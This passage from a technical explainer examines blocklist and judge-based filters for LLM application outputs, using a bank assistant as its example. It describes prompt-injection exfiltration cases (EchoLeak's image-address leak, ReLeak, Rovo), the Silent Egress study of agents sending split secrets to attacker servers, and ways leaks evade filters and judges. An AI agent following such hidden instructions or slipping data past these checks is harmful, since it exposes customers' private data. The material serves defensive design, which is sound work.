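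*Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* also covers requests for a complete Chinese translation or rewording of the protected file. For both, exact copies disappeared in 11 of 12 settings, but the judge model still gave the translations average leakage scores of 0.91 to 0.96 out of 1 and the reworded versions 0.85 to 0.95. The researchers tried each request up to three times and normally kept the response closest to the original, so a single attempt would leak somewhat less.

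On a measure of words shared with the original in the same order, the reworded files scored between 58% and 79%, and the Chinese translations between 17% and 23%. Many of the rewordings must have been fairly light, so a filter for short runs of words might have caught them. There would have been much less matching text for it to detect in the translations.

### Matching by meaning

Embedding similarity is the obvious way to detect paraphrased text. In the same experiment, the researchers used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to compare the original file with each copy. The average cosine similarity was between 0.90 and 0.96 for the reworded copies, but only between 0.28 and 0.39 for the Chinese translations. A filter with a threshold of 0.8, equivalent to the default in Arize's product, would catch the typical rewording but miss the typical translation. A threshold low enough to catch the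 translations would probably also flag a lot of unrelated text.

Some embedding models handle several languages much better. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, built an input filter from Japanese questions about export control and tested whether it would refuse 34 off-topic questions in English. The strongest multilingual models performed well, but results varied greatly between models.

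That test is easier for embeddings than blocking listed text would be. One of the filters that Rzepka and colleagues tested refuses a question if it is too far from the permitted topic. With an embedding model that places all English text far from all Japanese text, that filter would refuse every off-topic English question and get a perfect score. A blocklist releases whatever is far from its entries, so with the same embedding model it would release every leak translated from one language to the other.

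A developer could translate each response into English before comparing it with the list. Translation adds a delay and rarely restores the original wording, so the comparison still has to accept approximate matches.

Loose comparison can flag harmless text and miss real leaks. Ippolito and colleagues warn that their BLEU threshold probably counts some passages as copies that a person would not, and misses others that a person would recognise, so they doubt it would make a good filter. Both mistakes can happen with the refund rule. "Refunds above £500 can take ten working days" is a harmless answer that resembles the protected rule in wording and topic. "Ask for £499 and nobody senior will look at it" reveals the rule but shares almost no words with it, and may well get a lower similarity score.

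Embeddings don't help with encoded text, because an embedding model captures little of the meaning of a Base64 string. A filter that uses embeddings still needs a decoder.

### A second model as judge

A language model can read a response in context, recognise a translation and often decode a common encoding. Deep and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge in addition to substring matching, so that the application still reliably catches exact matches and may also catch disguised leaks. They add that this kind of detection can't be fully deterministic, so the judge might catch a leak once and miss the same leak another time.

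*Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* describes a filter that checks each response in two ways. GPT-5.4 compares the response with the protected file and estimates how much has leaked, on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate program measures the share of the file's words that appear in the response. The filter removes the response if GPT-5.4's score reaches 0.60 or the word overlap reaches 0.80. Across 12 types of attack, the filter cut average leakage scores from 0.76–0.95 to 0.00–0.39. It flagged none of the responses to 120 harmless requests.

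The improvement is partly a result of using the same judge's scores for the filter and the evaluation, since no response scoring 0.60 or more could remain in the results. If the judge underestimated a leak, the filter released it and the evaluation recorded a low score. Even by the judge's scores, the worst average of 0.39 means that a good deal of the file still leaked. The filter raised no false alarms in 120 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, and all the harmless requests were about a single skill.

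The paper also reports the filter's results on the translated and reworded files, but the columns for the different filters appear to be mislabelled. The judge gave those copies high scores, which suggests that the filter should have caught most of them.

Deep and colleagues also advise keeping any added check outside the user's influence, but this is only partly possible for a judge. The developer can keep the conversation out of the judge's input, but the judge has to read the response, and the attacker may have got the model to put a message for the judge there.

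Scale is a more basic problem for customer data. A judge can compare a response with one system prompt or one skill file, but the bank can't put a million account numbers into the prompt for every check. The bank could instead have the second model write out in plain digits any account number the response conveys, then look it up in the database. The model would handle number words, foreign languages and common encodings without needing access to the list. It could still fail to decode a number, or produce a false one that happens to belong to a customer. This approach seems to be untested.

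## Harm that matches no entry or leaves by another route

Even a filter that could undo every disguise would find only what is on its list. Some harmful responses contain nothing on the list. In other cases, listed text leaves the application through a channel that the filter doesn't check.

### Three kinds of harm with no entry

**Personal data missing from the database.** The bank's list comes from columns in its customer database, such as names and account numbers, but its assistant also reads emails and call notes. Suppose Priya emailed the bank to say she would miss two payments because she was having chemotherapy. If an injection makes the assistant reveal this to somebody else, the list may not catch it, because no column holds her diagnosis and the reply may not include an account number. Adding the whole email to the list wouldn't help much, because the model would probably summarise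 it.

Other data is too new to be on a blocklist. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and documents. One click by an employee could let an attacker steal emails, meeting details and one-time login codes. These codes usually expire within minutes, so a list refreshed five times a day would almost never contain a valid one.

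A blocklist of past responses misses a new kind of malicious response until an analyst adds it, so it is weakest against attacks on a few chosen victims. Suppose every scam on the bank's list sends customers to a fake website, and a new one gives them a phone number to call. If an analyst needs 50 replies to notice the scam and add the number, the list can stop 90% of a campaign of 500 replies but none of a campaign of 40.

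Prompt injection can cause harm by making a model omit information, which a blocklist can't detect because it only matches text that is present. Suppose a customer forwards a broker's loan offer and asks for a summary, but the offer contains a hidden instruction to leave out the early repayment fee. The summary gives the correct interest rate, term and monthly payment. Every sentence in it is true and harmless on its own, but the summary doesn't mention the fee.

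The payment order from the forged invoice looks just as harmless. To detect either attack, a program or a person has to compare the output with something else, such as the original loan offer or the account the supplier used last time.

### How missing entries limit recall

Let *s* be the share of harmful responses that contain or closely resemble an entry. If the filter recognises a share *r* of those, and flags a share *u* of the other harmful responses by luck, its overall recall is

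*R* = *sr* + (1 − *s*)*u*.

For a blocklist, *u* is close to zero, so recall is roughly *sr* and can't be much higher than *s*.

In an invented set of 100 harmful responses, 60 resemble a blocklist entry, 15 reveal unlisted personal data, 10 are new scams and 15 are hijacked answers. A filter that recognises 90% of the 60 catches 54, so its recall is 54%. Perfect matching would raise recall to only 60%. Adding the missing data to the list could help more, because the filter would then catch about 13 of the 15 leaks, but the hijacked answers would still get through.

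A developer who tests the filter only on variants of recorded attacks won't notice the problem, because *s* is 1 in that test and the measured recall is 90%.

Attackers can also lower *s* by switching to a form of harm that isn't on the list. If half of the 54 blocked attacks do this, only 33 of the 100 responses still resemble an entry, and recall drops to about 30% with the same list and matching method.

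### Routes other than the visible reply

The formula assumes that every harmful output passes through the filter, but in an application with tools, much of the output never appears in the chat window.

Personal data can leave through a tool call without appearing in the call's arguments. A filter can scan the text of an email before the agent sends it, but the agent may attach a file by name. The argument is then only "march-statement.pdf", and the account number is inside the file. The filter therefore has to check what the tool will send as well as what the model wrote.

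Web requests can leak data even if the agent has permission only to read pages. To fetch a page, an agent sends the page's address to a server, and the address can include extra text, such as a search term. Whoever runs the server can read that text in its logs. An injection can therefore leak data by making the agent request a page whose address contains the data.

Data in a link's address usually leaves only when the user clicks the link, but a chat window that displays an image fetches it automatically, which sends out any data in the image's address. The user may notice only a small or broken picture. A blocklist can still match the address if it checks the raw response before the application displays it. But if the application shows text while the check is still running, the browser may fetch the image before the filter finds a match, and deleting the image afterwards doesn't retrieve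 the data.

### EchoLeak and later cases

The best-known leak through an image is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and published its findings in June, after Microsoft finished the patch in May.

In the attack described in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information it had and put it in the address of an image, which the employee's browser then requested. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

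The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any emails or documents it had retrieved. A blocklist that checked the raw response might have stopped a listed account number in plain digits. But the attacker let Copilot select the data to steal, so a company relying on a blocklist would have had to predict everything a model might classify as sensitive.

Microsoft already had several protections. Its injection classifier missed the email, which read like instructions to a human colleague. Copilot removed ordinary links to outside websites, but not links written in a less common format. The chat page let the browser load images only from approved hosts, but one of those hosts, part of Microsoft Teams, would fetch other addresses on request, so it passed the data to the attacker.

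Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* lists the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use.

The same team, now part of the security company Cato Networks, announced three more attacks on Copilot in December 2026. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, describes them as "zero-click", like EchoLeak. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives the route that the data took in each:

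- an image address, which Microsoft's Bing service fetched
- a link inside a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that Copilot created, which Microsoft's own background processing later opened
- Python code that Copilot ran, which got around the restrictions on network access.

Data can leave by any of these routes without appearing in the text the user reads. With code, it may not appear in anything the model writes, because a short program can open a file and send its contents without quoting them. Researchers have paid little attention to this route. Only 3.5% of the 85 papers that Hossain and colleagues reviewed dealt with the security of code execution.

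Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed the last of them on 15 November, at least 87 days after Cato reported it. Cato knows of no affected customers. Cato sells protection against such attacks, but Microsoft's patches are good evidence that the flaws were real.

Other companies' assistants have had similar problems. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows that an injection could make Rovo, an assistant for workplace software, send out project tickets and internal documents. The attack worked despite an organisation-wide setting meant to control web searches.

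### Silent Egress

These incidents show that the routes exist, but not how often a check on the reply would miss a leak. Lan, Kaul and colleagues measured this in *Silent Egress* (2026), using an agent they built at eBay with the small model Qwen2.5 7B. They placed a fake secret in the agent's context and asked it to summarise a web page. The page's title, description, body or link text contained an instruction to send the secret to an attacker's server.

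At least one request reached that server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of those runs, the agent's final reply was harmless. A filter that checked only the reply could therefore have caught about 21 of the 423 leaks, even with a perfect list. None of the 120 runs with harmless pages produced a request to that server.

The 88% depends heavily on the set-up. The system prompt explained only how to use the tools and didn't tell the agent to protect the secret. When Rahman and Kim tested the same model in an agent with such an instruction, openly worded injections succeeded in 10% of trials and reworded ones in 62.5%. The 95% figure may carry over better to other systems, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden has no reason to disturb the reply.

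In half of the runs, the injection included instructions to split the secret into four pieces and send each in a separate request. Splitting reduced the share of runs in which anything reached the attacker from 99% to 77%, probably because a small model is less reliable at carrying out several steps in a row.

But splitting also makes the secret harder to detect. Lan and colleagues report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 96.7% of ordinary runs and 26.3% of split ones. They also report that it appeared somewhere in the first three requests in 15.8% of split runs. That is impossible under their definition, because any run that leaks in its first request also leaks in its first three. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain.

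If an agent sends an eight-digit account number two digits at a time, no single request contains the blocklist entry. The filter could join the pieces from one session, but if it can't tell their order, it has to try all 24 arrangements. Four unrelated pairs of digits would then match one of the bank's million account numbers by chance about 21% of the time.

Lan and colleagues also compared defences, with 30 runs for each. Without any defence, data reached the attacker in every run. A rule in the system prompt against following instructions from web pages cut this to 66.7% of runs. Marking the page with tags made no difference.

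One defence, a keyword filter, blocked any web address containing words such as "password", "secret" or "api_key". It triggered on only 7 of 30 runs (23.3%). The researchers suggest that the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the secret.

They didn't test that explanation, and their other figures count against it. If the agent had disguised the secret in the remaining 23 runs, the filter would have let it through and the attacker's server would have recorded it, but the server recorded nothing in any of the 30 runs. The agent apparently didn't try to send anything in those 23 runs, although it had tried in every run without a filter. It also made no attempts when the researchers used a filter for random-looking strings instead. Something else about the set-up may have changed, so 23.3% doesn't measure the keyword filter's recall.

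The example secret in the paper was also easy for the filter to detect because it contains the words "SECRET" and "API_KEY", which a real password or account number would rarely include.

### Defences that don't need to recognise the data

Willison (2025), commenting on EchoLeak, names three conditions for this kind of theft: the system can access private data, it reads text from an attacker, and it can send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. A blocklist removes none of them, because it blocks only outgoing data that matches an entry. The defences below instead restrict where data can go or which data an injection can reach.

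The application checks a **destination allow-list** before a tool runs. It reads the host name from the address and refuses the request if the host isn't on the list. The decision is the same whether the data is encoded, split into pieces or missing from the blocklist. In tests by Lan and colleagues, the agent tried to contact the attacker in all 30 runs, and the allow-list blocked every attempt.

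The application should compare the whole host name with the trusted one. In one injection that Rahman and Kim tested, the attacker's host name began with the name of the trusted host, and GPT-4o sent the secret there in 70% of trials. An exact comparison would have rejected the attacker's host name.

An allow-list also has to cover every route, including images and code. Even then, it may fail if an approved host forwards requests, as EchoLeak shows. Lan and colleagues warn about similar weaknesses, such as legitimate websites that attackers have taken over or that redirect visitors. The list doesn't help against direct injection, where the attacker is the user and receives the stolen data in the ordinary reply. The bank has to reply to its customers, so it still needs to check what those replies contain or restrict the assistant to retrieving the logged-in customer's records.

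**Separating the components** keeps the attacker's text away from the secrets. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and the confidential data and decides which tools to call. A second model, the reader, processes the untrusted page or email without access to the confidential data, so it can't send Priya's account number even if a hidden instruction tells it to.

This works well if the planner can decide what to do without knowing what is in the document. It can do that for "summarise this email" but not for "pay this invoice", because the account number is in the invoice. A developer could let the reader pass the planner only an account number and an amount, so that an injection couldn't give the planner new instructions. But an attacker's account number would still get through, because it is also an account number.

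**Tracking where data came from** can help with that payment. The application labels each value with its source, such as "customer record" or "email attachment", when the value enters the system, and copies the label to anything derived from it. The application checks the labels before a tool runs. For example, if a payee's account number came from an attachment, the application could ask the customer to phone the supplier to confirm the number.

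The labels can follow either the secret or the attacker's text. Rahman and Kim propose labeling the secret and refusing to send out anything derived from it. This would stop an encoded number, because the encoded version inherits the label. Lan and colleagues propose labeling everything from a web page, so that the application can block a tool call the page influenced. Neither team tested its proposal.

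Labels are hard to track through a language model because any part of the prompt could affect any sentence it writes, whereas ordinary code shows which variables went into a result. A cautious system would have to give every output all the labels in the prompt, and would then block or query almost everything. Tracking is more practical if the developer also separates the components so that each model call has fewer sources. Tracking also requires access to the application's internals, which a customer of a finished product usually doesn't have.

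### A comparison of the defences

Rahman and Kim compared several of these defences on an agent running Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They tested SecAlign, a published defence that trains a model to ignore instructions in a separate channel for untrusted text, and also tested the separate channel without that training. The split design was a simplified version of CaMeL, an earlier system that separates a planner from a reader. The table shows how often the secret leaked.

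| Defence | Reworded injections | Requests for an encoding unfamiliar to their filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 0% |
| Separate channel for the page | 38.8% | 6.7% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% | 16.7% |
| Destination allow-list | 0% | 0% |
| Planner and reader | 0% | 0% |

The leak rate was higher with SecAlign than with no defence, but this doesn't show that SecAlign made the agent less safe. Each figure comes from a single run, and two identical runs of an earlier test differed by about 8 percentage points according to the paper's counts, though the paper states a difference of about 13. SecAlign did work on a standard injection of the kind it was trained against, which succeeded in all 20 trials on the unprotected model and in none with SecAlign. The training doesn't seem to have carried over to injections that make an agent use a tool.

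The zeros follow from how the two designs work. The experiment counted a leak when the secret went to an untrusted host, and the allow-list blocks all requests to untrusted hosts. In the split design, one model reads the page without having the secret, while the planner has the secret but never sees the page. Rewording the attack can't change either fact, so the test can only measure whether the planner leaks the secret on its own. The paper is inconsistent on this point. It reports no leaks in 100 trials with openly worded attacks, but also mentions one slip by the planner in 100.

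There is much less evidence on how much these defences reduce an agent's usefulness. For the split design, Rahman and Kim report that the agent kept 90% of its usefulness, meaning that nine out of ten summaries of harmless pages named the main subjects. With only ten summaries, the true rate could be from about 60% to 98%. Summarising a page is also an easy case, because the planner doesn't need to know what the page says. Rahman and Kim note that CaMeL's developers found substantially larger losses on tasks where the next step depends on the content.

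The test could not measure how much legitimate work the allow-list would block, because the test agent had no legitimate reason to contact a host outside the list. A bank's payment agent might need only a few dozen approved hosts, and the bank could review each new one. A research assistant that has to open any website its user asks about could hardly work with such a list.

None of these defences would restore the missing fee in the loan summary. The reader in a split design can still follow the hidden instruction and leave the fee out, and the summary goes to the right customer. Tracking would show that the summary came from the broker's document, as the customer asked. The bank could have a second model compare the summary with the offer, though the hidden text might influence that model too. It could also copy the rate, term and fees from the offer into a fixed form, so that a blank fee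 box prompts the customer to check the original.

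## Harmless responses that are blocked

The bank could catch more leaks by listing more data and matching it more loosely, but it would also block more harmless replies. Harmless replies far outnumber leaks, so even a filter that rarely blocks a harmless reply can block many more harmless replies than leaks.

### The base rate

Suppose the bank's assistant produces 1,000,000 responses, 100 of them harmful, and the filter has 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate. It flags 90 harmful responses and about 5,000 harmless ones, so its precision is about 1.8%. The table shows the effect of changing only the false positive rate.

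| False positive rate | Harmless responses flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

Better recall hardly improves precision. If the filter caught all 100 harmful responses at a false positive rate of 0.5%, its precision would still be only 2%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a useless measure here because a filter that never flags anything would score 99.99%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point about rare events in general.

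Reviewing 5,090 flagged responses at two minutes each would take about 170 hours. At a rate of 0.5%, the filter wrongly blocks one reply in 200. A customer who gets 20 replies a month would have about a 10% chance each month of having at least one wrongly blocked, if the errors are independent.

Small tests can't rule out low false-alarm rates. Two of the three output filters that Unit 42 tested blocked none of 1,000 harmless responses, but their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million harmless responses.

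### What sets off false alarms

**Number formats.** A card pattern with a Luhn check flags about one in ten random sixteen-digit numbers. If 20,000 of the bank's million replies quote a random sixteen-digit order reference, it will flag about 2,000 of them. More elaborate tools also struggle with text full of numbers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested Presidio, an open-source tool that combines patterns with a language model for names, on maths tutoring chats. Presidio found 74.7% of the personal data, but only 25.4% of what it flagged was personal data, because it mistook mathematical notation for identifiers.

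A list of a million customers' names will match many people who aren't customers, and some phrases that aren't names. Once the filter lowercases the text, an entry for a customer called Mark Price matches "mark price", a futures trading term. Trained detectors make similar mistakes. In its model card for Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal data, OpenAI (2026) reports a precision of only 27.3% on text that spells out letters with words such as "charlie" and "oscar".

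**Test and fictional data.** A pattern for passwords or access keys matches both real ones and examples in a manual. OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to ignore placeholders, but still lists sample credentials among the model's likely false alarms. On CredData, a collection of code files, the model found 96.5% of the text in real credentials, but about a quarter of what it flagged was not part of a real credential.

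**The user's own details.** A customer who asks which phone number the bank has on file needs to see that number. *PII-Bench* (2025) tests whether a system can identify which personal details in a prompt are needed to answer the question, so that it can mask only the others.

**Public contact details.** A customer who has lost a card needs the bank's helpline number, which looks like any other phone number. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a Cisco detector that deliberately flags organisations' numbers as well as private ones and leaves the application to decide what to do with them. By the paper's labels, 0.41% of 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations contained a phone number. At that rate, even a perfect phone-number detector would flag about 4,100 conversations per million, and probably few of those would be leaks.

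**Quotations of an attack.** A blocklist entry for a scam's web address also blocks replies that quote the address to warn customers or explain the scam to staff. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured a related problem in trained classifiers that check prompts. One classifier's block rate for harmful prompts was 87 percentage points higher than for ordinary harmless prompts, but only 22 points higher than for deliberately difficult harmless prompts. For a second classifier, the gap narrowed only from 80 points to 71.

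### Many small errors in one response

An n-gram filter looks up every run of words in a response, so it has many chances to make a mistake. A 500-word response contains 491 ten-word sequences. If each lookup in a Bloom filter has a probability *p* of a chance match, the probability that the filter flags a harmless response is

1 − (1 − *p*)^491.

With *p* = 0.001 this is about 39%, which would make the filter unusable. With *p* = 0.000001 it is about 0.05%. The lower error rate only doubles the memory, from 14.4 to 28.8 bits per entry.

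Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers of standard benchmarks against MemFree's Bloom filter, which had an error rate of about 1%, and found that the errors accumulated over a text. In abstracts of scientific papers, only 1.38% of ten-token sequences matched, but 86.8% of the abstracts contained at least one match. At a match rate of 1.38%, a text of only about 150 sequences has about an 87% chance of containing a match.

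Some of these matches had causes other than chance. Summaries of US bills contained the long names of existing laws, which also occur in the training text. In a set of Russian texts, 42.9% of the sequences matched and nearly every text contained at least one match. The model's vocabulary is based on English, so it splits other languages into more tokens, and ten tokens may cover only two or three Russian words. A bank that serves customers in several languages should therefore count words instead of tokens, or use longer sequences for some languages.

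A false match makes MemFree reject one token, whereas a filter that blocks responses rejects the whole response. The bank can avoid blocking a response because of a chance false match by looking up each match in the full table, as it would for an account number.

Another option is to ignore isolated matches. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes a filter that joins consecutive matches into one longer quotation. If the bank acted only on two adjacent matches, the chance of a false alarm in the 500-word response would fall from 39% to about 0.05%, even with *p* = 0.001. The filter would then miss any copied passage of exactly ten words, because such a passage produces only one match.

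### The names ChatGPT would not output

Around the end of November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, reports that ChatGPT showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and forced users to start a new chat. Some users suspected a connection with the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild, who denied asking for his name to be removed. According to ZME Science, ChatGPT would discuss him as "David de Rothschild" and failed only on the exact words "David Mayer".

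404 Media reports the same error for two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Users also found it with Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Willison (2024) notes that the problem affected OpenAI's consumer apps but not its developer interface. The block therefore seems to have been a separate filter on the apps' output, with a short list of exact names, though OpenAI did not explain in its statements how it worked.

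ZME Science reports that OpenAI told the Guardian one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name and prevented it from appearing in responses". Mind Matters quotes a further statement to TechCrunch that ChatGPT may withhold certain information about people to protect their privacy.

A more likely explanation for some of the other names is that ChatGPT had made false claims about those people. One was Hood, an Australian mayor who later settled with OpenAI out of court. Another was Turley, against whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation. Blocking a name stops the application from repeating such claims, but it also blocks every true statement about that person and anyone who shares the name.

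Turley had not asked OpenAI to block his name. According to TechSpot, he never threatened to sue, and OpenAI never contacted him. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) adds that Zittrain hadn't asked for a block either, and wonders whether people have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten. The mistake was to block Turley's name in every context. The filter had matched the right person, so better matching would not have helped him.

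The error message also gave users no explanation. Zittrain compared it to Windows' blue error screen, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard research centre he directs.

OpenAI removed the block on "David Mayer" within days. When Entrepreneur tried again, ChatGPT replied that the name was relatively common and asked for more context, but the other five names still produced errors. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* also reports that other names remained blocked. In April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, found that ChatGPT still would not answer questions about Turley. Nobody seems to have published a later test of these names.

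### How accurate PII detectors are

A personal-data detector can find names and numbers that aren't on any list. OpenAI tested its detector, Privacy Filter, on several datasets, and Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it independently on 32 datasets. *PIIBench* (2026) combined ten datasets into one and tested older tools on it, including Presidio and a small model, XtremeDistil FiNER.

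| Detector | Dataset | Precision | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | PII-Masking-300k (synthetic, six languages) | 94.0% | 98.0% | OpenAI |
| Privacy Filter | SPY (synthetic medical and legal questions) | 41.4% | 79.5% | OpenAI |
| Privacy Filter | AI4Privacy (synthetic) | 86.2% | 84.9% | Uppala |
| Privacy Filter | Kiji (customer support, English) | 46.2% | 84.1% | Uppala |
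| Privacy Filter | Gretel (financial text, English) | 63.8% | 49.0% | Uppala |
| Presidio | PIIBench | 15.2% | 12.7% | *PIIBench* |
| XtremeDistil FiNER | PIIBench | 69.9% | 2.1% | *PIIBench* |

The rows are not directly comparable because OpenAI's figures here count tokens, while Uppala and *PIIBench* count a detection as correct only if its start and end are exactly right. If a detector finds "Anna" in "Anna Kowalska", OpenAI's method gives it partial credit, but the stricter method counts both a false alarm and a miss.

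SPY labels only the personal details of the person who wrote the text, so a detector loses precision when it correctly finds another person's name. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports only recall on SPY for this reason.

The customer-support and financial datasets are closest to the bank's traffic. More than half of Privacy Filter's detections in the customer-support dataset were wrong by the dataset's labels. In the financial dataset, it missed half of the personal data, mostly details in running text, such as employers' names. Uppala advises engineers to expect "false-positive rates of 40–55%" outside finance, but uses the term for the share of detections that are wrong, not the share of harmless text that the model flags. Based on the precision figures, between 46% and 69% of detections were wrong on Kiji, SPY and Nemotron-PII (another synthetic dataset).

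Presidio does especially badly on highly sensitive details. *REDACT* (2026) found that its recall on them was 7%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Patterns can still work well on fixed formats. The rules in *GLiNER Guard* reached an F1 score of 95.5% on bank cards. Presidio, however, found none of the 23 card numbers in *PIIBench*, possibly because it applies the Luhn check, which made-up card numbers usually fail.

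Hsu and Berlin give the most useful figures for estimating false alarms, because they measured false alarms on the 100,000 real conversations. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly reported a given type of data in at most 0.1% of conversations, then measured recall on synthetic test sets. Their own detector found 97.6% of the card numbers in AI4Privacy, while one from NVIDIA found 68.5% and one from the company Fastino found 56.8%. When they allowed five times as many false alarms, Fastino's recall rose to 81.5%, NVIDIA's to 70.7% and their own to 98.6%. Whether a looser threshold is worth the extra false alarms therefore depends heavily on the detector.

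The 0.1% limit applies to each type of data separately. With all twelve types that Hsu and Berlin's detector covers, false alarms could affect up to 1.2% of conversations. The true figure for the bank could be higher, because they count every real phone number as a correct detection, even a shop's public number.

The comparison also favours their detector because the language model that labelled its training data, GPT-5 Mini, also relabelled the test data using the same definitions. Their detector's recall on social security numbers was 92.3% with the new labels but 23.7% with the original ones. Some of the original labels were hard to defend, such as one that marked a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!". When two other language models checked a sample of the disputed AI4Privacy cases, their answers matched the new labels about 70% of the time.

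### Ways to reduce false alarms

Most remedies let some leaks through along with the harmless replies.

| Remedy | Harmless replies it saves | Leaks it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for the authorised user | Replies with the customer's own details | The customer's details, if somebody else is using the account |
| Two-field match | Order references that happen to match an account number | Account numbers without the second field |
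| Context rule | Numbers with no word such as "card" nearby | Card numbers with no such word nearby |
| Redaction | All but the redacted part of each reply | Parts of a value that the filter only partly recognises |
| Log-only mode | All | All, until the trial ends |

The best first step for account numbers is an exception for the authorised user. The filter already looks up each number, so it can release those that belong to the logged-in customer or to a payee the customer has saved. The exception should apply only to the chat reply. An attacker using indirect injection often wants the customer's own data, so the filter should still block the customer's number in a web address or in an email to a stranger. The bank can also exempt its own helpline number and published test card numbers with almost no loss of recall.

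In the earlier example, requiring a surname near the account number cut accidental matches from one in 100 to one in 100,000. But the rule misses leaks that contain the number alone, and nobody seems to have measured how common those are. If they make up 30% of leaks, a filter with 90% recall drops to 63%, and an attacker who knows the rule can ask for the number without the name. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a mathematical analysis of systems that match people's attributes, shows that requiring more matches soon makes false alarms very rare. But stricter requirements also miss more true matches, so tightening them can stop improving precision for a while.

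Rules that require context words can miss even more personal data. Hsu and Berlin searched the AI4Privacy texts for words that name the type of data, such as "credit card", in eight languages. Only 29.3% of the texts that both sets of labels marked as containing a card number had such a word anywhere, so a rule that required one would miss about 71% of them. With a broader list that included words such as "payment" and "number", the rule would miss 29%. For passport numbers, it would miss only 12% even with the narrow list. These figures may understate how much the rules would miss, because the new labels had already excluded many numbers that lacked context.

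Trained detectors depend on context too. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on about 1,200 personal details with no surrounding text and on similar sets with a clue before or after each detail. Recall was 86.3% with the clue before, 70.5% with the clue after and 58.4% without one. For phone numbers, recall was 91.9% with the clue before and 31.8% without one. If an application streams its replies, a clue that follows the number may also arrive too late for the detector to use.

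Redaction makes each false alarm less disruptive, though it doesn't reduce the number of them. If ChatGPT had removed only the words "David Mayer", users would have kept the rest of the answer and the chat. But the filter may remove only part of a secret. Privacy Filter's F1 score on CredData was 84.2% when OpenAI counted tokens but 61.7% when it required the exact start and end of each credential, so the model often marked too much or too little. The bank could redact the whole unbroken string around any match, though this would also remove a little more harmless text.

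In log-only mode, the filter records what it would have blocked but delivers every response, so in the million-response example it would let through 90 leaks that it could have stopped. The bank can avoid this by running the filter on stored responses first, or by still blocking private keys and passwords while it tests the other entries. The bank would need about 30,000 harmless responses with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.01%.

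Somebody has to read the flagged responses, because counting every flag as an error is misleading. Hsu and Berlin tried this and could not set a meaningful limit of 0.1%, because real phone numbers alone appeared in 0.41% of conversations. A log of matches also omits the leaks that the filter missed. To measure recall, the bank has to add known leaks to the test, such as replies that contain its canary values.

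## How the list itself can leak data or be turned against its owner

A blocklist of customer records is one more copy of the data it protects. A bank may keep its customer database behind strict access controls, but the filter needs its own copy wherever it checks responses. If the bank buys the filter from a vendor, that copy may leave the company.

The filter's log can also leak personal data, which is easy to overlook. If the filter blocks a reply containing 41117302 and logs all of it, the log holds a real account number and whatever the model wrote about the account's owner, and such data builds up over time. The bank can log the matching blocklist entry's ID instead of its text, and keep full replies only briefly, where only reviewers can read them. Recorded malicious responses raise the same problem if an analyst stores them whole. The scam message to Priya, for example, contains her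 name.

### Hashed identity numbers

Exact data matching stores hashes instead of the numbers themselves. No one knows a practical way to reverse a good hash function, but an attacker who steals the hashes can recover the numbers by guessing. A US social security number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion of them. The attacker hashes every possible number and looks for the stolen value among the results. Ed Felten, then chief technologist at the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, described this attack in a 2012 post for the agency. He wrote that a laptop could do it in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. By 2024, according to FTC staff, it took seconds.

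A longer list offers no more protection, because the attacker can compare the hash of each guess with all the stolen hashes at once. British account numbers are even easier to guess, with only 100 million possibilities. Card numbers have sixteen digits, but the first six or eight identify the issuer and the last is the Luhn check digit, so an attacker who knows which bank issued the cards has between ten million and a billion numbers to try.

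A stolen Bloom filter is almost as revealing, even though it contains no readable entries. The attacker can test all 100 million account numbers against it. If the filter holds a million entries and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 1.1 million numbers will pass, and 91% of those will be actual entries.

### What a secret key adds

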